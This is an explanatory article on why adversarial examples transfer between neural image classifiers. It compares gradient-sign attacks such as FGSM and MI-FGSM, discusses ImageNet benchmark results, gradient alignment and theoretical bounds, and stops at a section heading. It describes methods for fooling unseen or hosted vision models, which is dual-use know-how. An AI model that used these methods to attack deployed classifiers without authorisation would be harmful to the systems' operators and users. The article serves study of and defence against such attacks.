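# Why adversarial examples transfer between neural networks, and what the sign and the magnitude of the gradient contribute

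## What does it mean for an adversarial example to transfer?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the best-known cases, the attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts that people hardly notice, and a neural network that had recognised the picture now mislabels it. The attacker normally needs the network's weights to calculate these changes. Yet an image built to fool one network often fools another, even one with a different architecture that the attacker has never had access to. Researchers call this transfer. The network used for the calculation is the surrogate model, and the unseen network is the victim model.

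Transfer matters for security because it lets an attacker fool a model without access to its weights and gradients. This is called a black-box attack, as opposed to a white-box attack, which uses them. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) demonstrated a black-box attack in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They printed an altered photograph of a washing machine and pointed a phone's image-recognition app at the print. The app misidentified the image, although they had built it without access to the app's model.

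Researchers still disagree about why separately trained networks share such mistakes. Most attacks follow the gradient of the surrogate's loss, and researchers also disagree about whether to keep only its sign (up or down for each pixel) or its magnitude as well.

### The loss, the input gradient and the perturbation budget

An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$ and returns a label. The image is a list of $N$ numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, so a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has $N = 150{,}528$. A neural network classifier computes a probability $p(y|x)$ for every possible label $y$ and returns the most probable one. Its loss $J(x,y)$ measures how badly it does when the true label is $y$. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, $J(x,y) = -\log p(y|x)$, which is about 0.1 when the network gives the true label a probability of 90% and about 4.6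 when it gives 1%.

An attacker raises the loss that training lowered, by changing the image instead of the weights. The input gradient $\nabla_x J(x,y)$, the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value, shows how to change the image. A positive entry means that increasing that pixel value would raise the loss, and a larger entry means that the loss would rise faster. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also computes the gradients for training, computes all 150,528 entries in one pass.

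Some limit has to keep the altered image close to the original. Write $\delta$ for the perturbation, the difference between the two. The $L_\infty$ norm of $\delta$ is its largest single entry, ignoring signs. The $L_2$ norm is its ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Most work on transfer uses the $L_\infty$ norm and sets a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the most that any pixel value may change, so that the attacker's problem becomes

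$$\max_{\delta}\; J(x+\delta,\,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

The choice of norm affects which step an attacker will want to take. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* that if every pixel value moves by the full $\varepsilon$, the perturbation has an $L_2$ length of $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of pixel values. For a 224 × 224 colour image, that is 388 times $\varepsilon$. An $L_\infty$ budget therefore permits a very long move in Euclidean distance if the attacker spreads it over all the pixels.

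An attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack is meant to produce one particular wrong label, so it lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the true one.

### The first reports of transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced adversarial examples for deep networks and reported that they transfer in the same paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest perturbation, in the $L_2$ norm, that would give an image a chosen wrong label. Then they split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. The second network misclassified 5.9% of the examples built on the first, compared with 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations from an average of about 0.06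 per pixel to 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1), the error rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise. Transfer evidently depends on how far past the surrogate's own boundary the attacker goes. It also depends on the pair of models. Among six small digit classifiers, the rate at which one misclassified examples built on another ranged from 2% to 87.1%.

Victims also tend to make the same mistake as the surrogate. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) generated adversarial digits on a deep network and tested them on a much simpler linear classifier. When both models misclassified a digit, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. We would expect far less agreement if the perturbation caused unrelated errors in the two models, since each digit has nine possible wrong labels.

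In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained five types of learner on MNIST, namely neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which look up the most similar training images. For each pair, they measured the share of examples built on one model that the other misclassified. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples built on logistic regression, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42%. Neural networks were the hardest to fool, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27% of the examples depending on the type of surrogate, with the highest rate for examples built on another neural network. Papernot and colleagues also attacked image classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, which misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the examples, but they first trained their surrogate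 on the victim's answers to 800 queries. Most later work studies a harder setting, in which the attacker never queries the victim. A review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), also describes transfer between tasks, for instance from a network that divides a picture into regions to one that detects objects in it.

### Four ways to build the perturbation

Szegedy's search was slow. Nearly all the attacks that follow use a step rule, a function that turns the input gradient into a change of the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the simplest, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

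$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

Here $x^{adv}$ is the adversarial example, and the sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, or with 0 if the entry is zero. Each pixel value with a nonzero gradient therefore moves up or down by the whole budget in a single step. If the loss were linear in the image, no other perturbation within the budget would raise it more.

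Suppose that three pixel values have gradients of 0.5, −0.1 and 0.02. FGSM takes a sign step, which uses only the sign of each gradient, so it moves the pixels by $+\varepsilon$, $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$. A rescaled step instead moves pixels with larger gradients further. Dong and colleagues describe the simplest version for an $L_2$ limit, the fast gradient method, which divides the gradient by its length and multiplies the result by $\varepsilon$. It would move the first pixel 25 times as far as the third.

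One step relies on a single gradient, taken at the original image. Kurakin and colleagues therefore applied the same rule many times with a small step size $\alpha$ and computed a new gradient after each step. They called this the basic iterative method, and later papers call it I-FGSM:

$$x^{adv}_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x^{adv}_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t,y)\big)\Big\}, \qquad x^{adv}_0 = x .$$

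The index $t$ counts the steps. The clipping function keeps each pixel value within $\varepsilon$ of the original, and in Kurakin's version it also keeps all values between 0 and 255. Attackers now usually set $\alpha = \varepsilon/T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) notes that the steps then cannot add up to more than the budget. This makes clipping to $\varepsilon$ unnecessary. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a close relative of I-FGSM, still needs it because PGD starts from a random point near the image and its step size has no such restriction.

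Dong and colleagues added momentum, a running total of past gradients that steadies the direction of the steps. Their method, MI-FGSM, has two lines:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t,y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{adv}_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x^{adv}_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\} .$$

The vector $g_t$ is the running total, with $g_0 = 0$. Dividing each gradient by its $L_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, puts gradients from different steps on the same scale. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. The method reduces to I-FGSM when $\mu = 0$, while the usual setting of $\mu = 1$ makes $g_t$ the plain sum of all the normalised gradients so far.

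Every step of MI-FGSM is a sign step, but the gradients' magnitudes still influence which way a pixel moves, though not how far it moves in one step. If a pixel's normalised gradients over three steps are 3, −1 and −1 in some small unit, their sum is +1, so the third step still moves the pixel up even though two of the three gradients pointed down.

The last of the four, NI-FGSM, comes from Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*. They borrowed an idea of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov and took the gradient a little way ahead, at the point to which the accumulated momentum is already carrying the image:

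$$x^{nes}_t = x^{adv}_t + \alpha \cdot \mu \cdot g_t .$$

The rest is the same as MI-FGSM, except that the gradient is computed at $x^{nes}_t$ instead of $x^{adv}_t$. The formula as printed makes the look-ahead tiny. The absolute values of the entries in each normalised gradient sum to 1, so after nine steps those in $g_t$ sum to at most 9, spread over some 150,000 pixel values. The look-ahead then shifts an average pixel by less than a ten-thousandth of a step. Dividing the gradient by the mean of its absolute values instead of their sum makes the look-ahead comparable to a real step, but changes no sign in MI-FGSM. Two programs that produce the same MI-FGSM examples may therefore produce different NI-FGSM examples.

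### The usual test on ImageNet

Most papers use a test that goes back to Dong and colleagues, who drew 1,000 images from the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and used only images that all their models classified correctly. The maximum perturbation was 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, and the iterative attacks took 10 steps. Later papers write this as $\varepsilon = 16/255$ with steps of $1.6/255$. Kurakin and colleagues had stopped at 16 because people see such a perturbation as slight noise, if they notice it at all. Some papers depart from these settings. Lin and colleagues set the step size to $\alpha = \varepsilon/T$ in their algorithm, where $T$ is the number of steps, but list 16 steps of 1.6 in their experimental settings, which would exceed the maximum perturbation without clipping.

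The test measures the attack success rate, the share of adversarial examples that the tested model misclassifies. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing which model was tested. When Dong and colleagues used MI-FGSM to build examples on Inception-v3, a convolutional network from Google, Inception-v3 itself misclassified 100% of them and its successor, Inception-v4, misclassified 48.8%. A related network trained partly on adversarial examples from several models misclassified 7.8%.

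The success rate of a transfer attack depends as much on the perturbation budget as on the victim model. RobustBench, a public collection of defended models, sets $\varepsilon = 4/255$ for ImageNet, and *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), which assembled 190 models, uses the same budget. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), the larger budget of 16/255 may exaggerate real transfer. In its tests of untargeted attacks at 4/255, the highest average success rate was only 14.3%. Success rates at 16/255 are useful for comparing attacks, but they are a poor guide to how often an attacker with a smaller budget would succeed.

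In February 2026, Wang, Ge and colleagues published a benchmark for comparing transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They had collected more than a hundred attacks and found that several newer ones did not beat older methods under the same settings. They use a set of 1,000 images, resized to 224 × 224 pixels. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) uses the same kind of set and traces it to an adversarial competition at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. The benchmark's perturbation budget is 16/255, with 10 steps of 1.6/255 for untargeted attacks and 300 steps for targeted ones.

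The default surrogate is ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The victims are seven other standard networks. VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 are also convolutional, while ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate the patches to one another. The benchmark adds five defences. Adversarial training includes adversarial examples in the training data. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label. HGD, NRP and DiffPure try to remove the perturbation from the image before it is classified.

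The "Average" column in the benchmark's tables includes ResNet-50, the surrogate on which the attacker built the examples. Success on ResNet-50 is a white-box result, not evidence of transfer, so the column doesn't measure transfer alone. For MI-FGSM, the published average over all thirteen models is 38.3%, but the average over the twelve unseen models is 33.1%. The last column below gives the average over the unseen models for all four basic attacks, calculated from Wang and colleagues' figures.

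| Attack | On the surrogate (%) | Published average, 13 models (%) | Average of the 12 unseen models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 30.3 | 28.7 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 27.7 | 21.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 38.3 | 33.1 |
| NI-FGSM | 100.0 | 40.0 | 35.0 |

Excluding the surrogate also widens FGSM's lead over I-FGSM, from 2.6 percentage points in the published averages to 7.0 on unseen models, because I-FGSM's near-perfect score on the surrogate had hidden most of its weakness on the other models.

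Even the average over unseen models mixes very different cases. MI-FGSM succeeds on 57.9% of images against VGG-16 and on 14.5% against ViT. Success rates against defended models are also hard to interpret, because Wang and colleagues count every wrong prediction, including on images the victim would have misclassified without an attack, whereas Papernot and colleagues defined transfer as a change in the victim's prediction. The adversarially trained model has an error rate between 39.7% and 40.8% under all four attacks in the table, regardless of how well they do against the other networks, so many of its errors probably have nothing to do with the perturbation.

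## Do different networks share directions of weakness?

In the geometric explanation of transfer, an attacker moves an image in a direction that raises the surrogate's loss. If the same direction also raises the victim's loss, a long enough move takes the image across both models' decision boundaries, the surfaces in image space where a model's predicted label changes. Because images have so many pixel values, the directions that raise the two models' losses need only be loosely aligned.

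### How little agreement transfer needs

Write $g$ for the surrogate's input gradient at an image and $g'$ for the victim's. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the victim's loss changes by approximately

$$\delta \cdot g' = \|\delta\|_2 \, \|g'\|_2 \cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $\delta$ and $g'$. This is a first-order estimate: it treats the victim's loss as a straight slope around the image. The attacker controls $\delta$ but doesn't know $g'$.

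With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 and the usual budget of $\varepsilon = 16/255$, a full sign step on a 224 × 224 colour image has an $L_2$ length of $388 \times 16/255 = 24.3$. The victim's loss rises by about the product of this length, the length of the victim's gradient and the cosine. Suppose the victim gives the true label a probability of 90%, a loss of about 0.1. No other label can overtake it until that probability falls below 50%, at a loss of 0.69, so the perturbation has to add about 0.59. If the cosine is 0.024, a gradient of length 1 is enough to produce that increase.

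A random direction has a typical cosine of only $1/\sqrt{150{,}528} = 0.0026$ with the gradient, and it is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. To gain 0.59 from such a direction, the attacker would need a victim whose gradient is more than nine times as long. Goodfellow and colleagues likewise noted that noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector, so it often has almost no effect. This is why random noise hardly raised the error rate in Szegedy's tests.

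*Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports a measured average cosine of 0.024 between the gradients of surrogates and unseen models under MI-FGSM. The average was 0.032 under the paper's own attack, and 0.185 among the surrogates with MI-FGSM. A cosine of 0.024 means an angle of 88.6 degrees, so the two gradients are almost perpendicular, yet it is nine times the typical cosine for a random direction. The cosine between the finished perturbation and the unseen model's gradient will differ from these figures, because a sign step does not point exactly along the surrogate's gradient and an iterative attack adds up many steps.

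For a sign step, we can also count how many pixel values move in the direction that raises the victim's loss. Each one that does adds $\varepsilon |g'_i|$ to the loss, and each one that doesn't subtracts the same amount. If all entries of $g'$ had the same magnitude, moving 51% of the pixel values in the right direction would give a cosine of 0.02 between the step and $g'$. With random signs, typically 50% would be right, give or take 0.13 percentage points.

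*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes the surrogate's gradient as a mixture of a component that other models share and a component specific to the surrogate. An earlier analysis had found the specific component mostly in fine image detail. If two gradients are equally long and their specific components are unrelated, a cosine of 0.024 means that the shared component is about 15% as long as the whole gradient ($\sqrt{0.024} = 0.155$).

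The estimate is least reliable for large perturbations, because the gradient changes as the perturbation grows. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024) tracked the gradient on 500 images each from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and a 100-category version of ImageNet. In every network tested, the gradient a short distance from the image was nearly perpendicular to its original direction. "Nearly perpendicular" can still mean a cosine well above 0.0026, so the loss may keep rising, but we can't calculate by how much from the gradient at the original image alone.

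### The linearity hypothesis

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. A linear model computes the sum $w \cdot x$ of its weights times the pixel values. If each of $n$ pixel values moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of a weight. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, this growth is proportional to $n$. A 224 × 224 colour image has 192 times as many values as an MNIST digit, so with equal average weight magnitudes the same $\varepsilon$ increases the sum 192 times as much. The perturbation's terms all increase the sum, whereas the image's own $n$ terms partly cancel because some are positive and some negative.

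Deep networks are nonlinear, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST digit along the FGSM direction by different amounts and plotted the network's raw score for each label. The scores changed in nearly straight segments, and its wrong predictions stayed the same over a wide range of $\varepsilon$. They concluded that adversarial examples fill broad regions instead of isolated pockets. An attacker only needs to take a large enough step in a direction that has a positive dot product with the gradient.

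To explain why a second network's gradient should have a positive dot product with the same perturbation, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed that all the networks resemble the linear classifier one would train on the same data. Because learning algorithms generalise, this classifier learns similar weights from different subsets of the data, so the directions that fool it also stay similar. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear explanation "currently generally accepted".

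When a deep network and a linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, which supports this hypothesis. Goodfellow and colleagues ran the same comparison with a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is far from linear because its units respond only to inputs close to a learned centre. It chose the deep network's wrong label 54.3% of the time when both were wrong. That is less than the linear classifier's agreement, as the hypothesis predicts, but far more than the one in nine expected by chance. They attributed the excess to a strong linear component in the RBF network's behaviour. If agreement from a non-linear model also counts as a sign of linearity, it is hard to say what result would have counted against the hypothesis. Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that it doesn't explain all the mistakes that transfer.

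*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption. A network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, is exactly linear within each of many small regions. The paper's method computes which regions a straight line crosses. An image and its FGSM example lay in different regions, and a line in the FGSM direction tended to cross more regions than one in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the hypothesis.

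It does falsify a strict version, in which the network is linear from the image to the adversarial example. But a curve made of many short segments with similar slopes is still almost straight, so the number of regions matters less than how much the slope changes between them. Transfer only requires the victim's loss to keep rising along the perturbation. Goodfellow's score plots are compatible with a weaker version, in which the network is only nearly linear, but they come from a network trained on digits. The gradients changed direction in the 2024 test, which suggests that photographs are a harder case.

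### How many directions two networks share

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated how many directions of weakness two models share. For each image, they looked for as many mutually perpendicular perturbations as possible, each no longer than $\varepsilon$ in the $L_2$ norm and strong enough to raise the surrogate's loss by at least $\gamma$, according to a first-order estimate. These perturbations span the adversarial subspace, and their number is its dimension.

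To raise the loss by $\gamma$, each perturbation needs a cosine of at least $c = \gamma / (\varepsilon \|g\|_2)$ with the gradient. (The paper prints this fraction upside down.) The squared cosines between a fixed vector and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most $1/c^2$ perpendicular directions can qualify. An attacker can reach that maximum by rotating the coordinate axes until the gradient is spread evenly over the required number of them. The maximum is 25 directions if a cosine of 0.2 is enough to cause an error, and 100 if 0.1 is enough.

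Tramèr and colleagues tried several values of $\gamma$, kept the one that produced the most misclassified perturbations, and tested those perturbations on a second model, the victim. With two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, an average of 44.28 perpendicular directions per image fooled the surrogate, and 24.87 of these also fooled the victim. Random perturbations from the space that the directions span fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the victim 89% of the time, so adversarial perturbations were not limited to the directions they had constructed.

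This is where the often-quoted figure of about 25 shared dimensions comes from, but it applies only to fully connected networks on digits. With two convolutional networks, Tramèr and colleagues found 15.18 directions on the surrogate, of which 2.24 transferred. Their perturbations were also large. An $L_2$ length of 5 on an image of 784 pixels is about 0.18 per pixel, almost three times the usual ImageNet limit of 0.063.

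One of their less successful methods, which is relevant to the linearity hypothesis, searched for perturbations only within the region around the image where the surrogate is exactly linear. 17% of these perturbations transferred, compared with 95% for an ordinary gradient step, so most perturbations that transfer leave that region. The difference may be partly due to size, since the restricted search can find smaller perturbations that barely cross the surrogate's boundary.

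### How close the decision boundaries are

The same paper measured how far apart two models' decision boundaries are. Tramèr and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network on MNIST, then moved each test image in a straight line until a model's prediction changed. They used three kinds of direction: towards the nearest test image of another class, along an adversarial perturbation, and towards a random input that the model assigned to another class. The distance between two models' boundaries along a line is the distance between the points where their predictions change.

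In all three kinds of direction, the boundaries of most pairs of models were closer to each other than either was to the image. For example, in the direction of another class, the logistic regression's boundary lay about 4 units from the image, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 unit from that boundary. The closeness in random directions suggests that the models have learned similar boundaries in general, rather than merely sharing a few weak spots.

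In the adversarial direction, a neural network's boundary lay on average 1.64 units from the image, and a second network's boundary was 0.32 units from the first. An attacker who goes about 20% further than necessary to fool the surrogate should therefore also fool the average victim. That fits Szegedy's finding that larger perturbations transferred much better. Adversarial training of the victim increased the gap to 0.63 units, still far too little to stop a perturbation of length 5. The gaps in the adversarial direction were much larger only when the surrogate was a support vector machine. Tramèr and colleagues thought this was probably because their implementation trained a separate classifier for each digit.

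### A condition for transfer, and a case where it fails

Tramèr and colleagues proved a limited version of the claim that accurate but vulnerable models always share their adversarial examples. Their proof covers models with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, that compute $w \cdot \phi(x) + b$, where the function $\phi$ turns the image into a list of features. In a deep network, $\phi$ is everything except the last layer. The perturbation moves each image towards the average image of the other class, so it requires no surrogate.

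The theorem has two conditions. The first is that the weights $w$ have a positive cosine $\Delta$ with the difference between the two classes' average features, and that $\Delta$ is much larger than the model's error rate. The second is that the move in pixel space carries over to the features. Let $s$ be the distance that an image's features move towards the other class, in units of half the distance between the two averages, and $t$ the distance that they move sideways, in the same units. The condition is then

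$$\mathbb{E}(s) \ge 1 + \frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta}\, \mathbb{E}|t| .$$

In words, the features must on average move at least half of the way to the other class, plus an allowance for sideways movement. If both conditions hold, the perturbation fools the model with a probability above zero. That is a weak conclusion, so the measured error rates are more informative. Tramèr and colleagues tested four models on telling 3s from 7s, with perturbations of length 4:

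| Model | Accuracy on clean digits (%) | Accuracy on shifted digits (%) | Cosine $\Delta$ | Second condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2 | 39 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3 | 51 | 0.51 | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3 | 43 | 0.68 | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9 | 76 | 0.79 | No |

The first three models did about as badly as guessing or worse, although nobody had computed a gradient. Here transfer follows from the data, because any accurate linear or quadratic model for this task has to rely on roughly the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. The theorem doesn't apply to the convolutional network, which is the closest to the ones people use today, but that network still misclassified 24% of the shifted digits.

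Tramèr and colleagues also constructed a case where transfer fails. On the ordinary 3s and 7s, gradient perturbations transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. They then altered two pixels in the centre of every image so that the two values had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. A linear model can't use this pattern because neither pixel identifies the digit by itself. A quadratic model can multiply the two values, and the sign of the product identifies the digit. Both models were still easy to fool, the linear one by a standard gradient perturbation and the quadratic one by changing the signs in the centre, but neither perturbation fooled the other model.

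The dataset is artificial, and the paper leaves open whether any real dataset has this property. The example still disproves the general claim, because it shows that two models can be accurate, vulnerable and trained on the same images without sharing adversarial examples, if they rely on different information in the images. A separate explanation of transfer is based on the features that networks learn from data.

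### Why some pairs of models transfer better than others

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used the first-order estimate to separate the influences on transfer. If the attacker takes a step of length $\varepsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient, the victim's loss rises by

$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon \, \|g'\|_2 \cdot \frac{g \cdot g'}{\|g\|_2 \, \|g'\|_2} \le \varepsilon \, \|g'\|_2 .$$

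The right-hand side is the gain from a white-box attack. Transfer thus depends on the size of the victim's gradient and on gradient alignment, the cosine between the two gradients. The size limits the gain from any attack, and the alignment is the fraction of the white-box gain that the transfer attack achieves. For a sign step, the white-box gain is $\varepsilon \|g'\|_1$, and the fraction is $\mathrm{sign}(g) \cdot g' / \|g'\|_1$.

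They added the variability of the surrogate's loss as a third influence:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_D[\ell^2] - \mathbb{E}_D[\ell]^2 ,$$

where the average runs over surrogates trained on different samples $D$ of the same kind of data. If the loss changes a lot from one sample to the next, the attacker may have found a peak that exists only in this particular surrogate. Unlike the other two, $V$ is not part of the first-order formula. It concerns whether the attack's search ends up somewhere that also matters to the victim, a question closely related to the flatness of the loss.

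The size of the victim's gradient helps explain why adversarial examples can transfer better in one direction than in the other. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples, it misclassified 19.6% of the examples built on the original network, while the original misclassified 40.9% of those built on the adversarially trained one. Alignment alone can hardly explain this difference, because the cosine between two gradients is the same in both directions.

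Demontis and colleagues tested all three influences using classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained victims and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 digits and repeated the experiment ten times. The models included support vector machines, logistic regression, ridge classifiers and small neural networks, each in a more complex version and a simpler one with stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights during training. For every type of model, the simpler version had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack. Gradient size can only be used to compare vulnerability within a type, since the complex logistic regression had the largest gradients of all the models but wasn't the most vulnerable.

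Gradient alignment correlated significantly with the ratio between the victim's error rates under transfer and white-box attack, as the formula predicts. Surrogates with lower variability also transferred better, and for every type of model the simpler version was the better surrogate. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it. The main results also held on a second task, detecting malicious Android apps, where the attacker could only add features to an app. However, all of these models are much smaller than an ImageNet network, and the largest neural networks used as surrogates had two hidden layers.

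### What gradient similarity and smoothness can guarantee

*TRS* (Yang et al., 2021) proves bounds on the probability that a targeted adversarial example transfers, and reports that the bounds for untargeted attacks have a similar form. The theorems assume that both models are $\beta$-smooth, meaning that the gradient changes between any two points by at most $\beta$ times the distance between them. A model with a small $\beta$ is therefore nearly linear. The theorems also assume that the perturbation's $L_2$ length is at most $\varepsilon$.

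For the upper bound, they also assume that no gradient of either model is longer than $B$:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi + \xi'}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B \left(1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1 + \bar S}{2}}\right) - \beta \varepsilon^2} .$$

Here $\xi$ and $\xi'$ are the two models' average losses on clean images, $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that either model assigns to the chosen wrong label on any clean image, and $\bar S$ is the highest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients for any image and label. The proof uses the fact that one perturbation cannot align fully with two gradients that point in different directions.

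The bound depends only mildly on alignment, since the bracket equals 2 when the gradients are parallel and 1.71 when they are perpendicular. The gradients' size and the smoothness can change the bound more. The theorem also requires a positive denominator, which is a strict condition at the usual ImageNet budget, where $\varepsilon$ is 24.3 in the $L_2$ norm. Even for perfectly linear models with perpendicular gradients and an $\ell_{\min}$ of 10, no gradient may be longer than 0.24 anywhere, whereas the victim's gradient in the example at the start of this section had a length of 1.

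The lower bound is more complicated:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge (1-a) - (\eta + \eta') - \frac{\varepsilon(1+a) + c(1-a)}{c' + \varepsilon} - \frac{\varepsilon(1-a)}{c' + \varepsilon}\sqrt{2 - 2\underline{S}} .$$

The probability that the attack fails on the surrogate is at most $a$. The models' error rates on clean images are $\eta$ and $\eta'$, and the lowest cosine between their gradients is $\underline{S}$. The constants $c$ and $c'$ are based on the ratio of the change in loss that the attack needs to the length of the gradient. The constant $c$ is the surrogate's largest ratio over all images, after an allowance of $\beta\varepsilon^2/2$ is added to the change in loss, and $c'$ is the victim's smallest ratio, after the same allowance is subtracted.

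Yang and colleagues read this bound as $C - k\sqrt{1 - \underline{S}}$ with positive constants $C$ and $k$, so that a higher cosine guarantees more transfer. The bound shows which way the cosine affects transfer, but we can't use it to predict a success rate. Suppose that the surrogate and the victim are the same model, that it makes no errors and that the attack always works. Transfer is then certain, but the formula reduces to $(c' - c)/(c' + \varepsilon)$, which cannot be positive because $c'$ is now the minimum and $c$ the maximum of essentially the same quantity, so the bound guarantees nothing even in the easiest possible case.

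Their experiments are better evidence for smoothness. They trained groups of models with a penalty on the cosine between the members' gradients, and compared this with a combined penalty that also kept gradients small near each image. On MNIST, under a 50-step white-box PGD attack on the whole group with a budget of 0.1, accuracy was 0.0% with the cosine penalty alone and 93.0% with the combined penalty. These figures mix two effects, since smaller gradients also make each member harder to fool by itself. An older defence with a similar cosine penalty provides more direct evidence, because adversarial examples made against one member still fooled the others. The geometric reason is that two decision boundaries can zigzag around each other, perpendicular almost everywhere yet very close together.

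Smoothness helps the defender when the victim is smooth and the attacker when the surrogate is. Smooth models resist transfer in these experiments, since a smooth victim limits how much a given perturbation can raise its loss. The simpler, smoother models of Demontis and colleagues were the best surrogates, since a smooth surrogate gives the attacker a gradient that stays valid over a longer distance. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) therefore rewrites the upper bound for untargeted attacks with separate values of $\beta$ and $B$ for each model. A defender controls only the victim's values.

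### Later tests of alignment

Several studies have compared gradient alignment with transfer. In *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018), the cosine between gradients was "an almost perfect predictor" of transfer between different arrangements of one defence. *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (2024) found that models distributed over more nodes had gradients less similar to the surrogates', which was consistent with its transfer results. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020), a higher cosine went with lower accuracy under attack for every pair of models ($p < 0.001$). But in many cases the cosine barely fell as the surrogate was trained past the point of best transfer, so other factors must also have affected transfer.

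The surrogate's smoothness may help explain transfer. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) built adversarial examples on a ResNet-18 (the surrogate) and tested them on a VGG-16 (the victim), both trained on CIFAR-10. The two networks had similar gradients when they were trained the same way, especially with methods that blend training images. But the most effective surrogates were always those trained for smoothness, however the victim was trained. Gradient similarity on clean images is evidently not enough to pick the best surrogate.

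The most recent tests suggest that how networks were trained can matter more than their architecture in determining whether they share weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compared maps of the image regions to which each classifier is most sensitive. The maps had near-zero similarity whenever at least one of the two classifiers had ordinary training, and consistently positive similarity when both were adversarially trained, even with different architectures. Transfer followed the same pattern. Among the adversarially trained classifiers, plain PGD did about as well as the strongest attack designed for transfer, as we would expect if transfer depends mainly on how similar the victim is to the surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also found that adversarially trained surrogates transfer better. However, it found that networks with ordinary training transfer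 well within a family too, for example from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201 or from a tiny vision transformer to a larger one.

All this evidence is correlational, since models with similar gradients also tend to have similar training or architectures. The similarity that matters for transfer also depends on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) ran two attacks on the same set of detectors. Transfer depended more on a shared backbone (the network that extracts features from the image) for one attack, and more on shared pretraining and training data for the other. The study did not measure gradients, but a single gradient cosine for each pair of models could not explain both patterns. A low success rate may therefore be due to an unsuitable surrogate or attack rather than a robust victim.

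## Does transfer come from features that all networks learn from the data?

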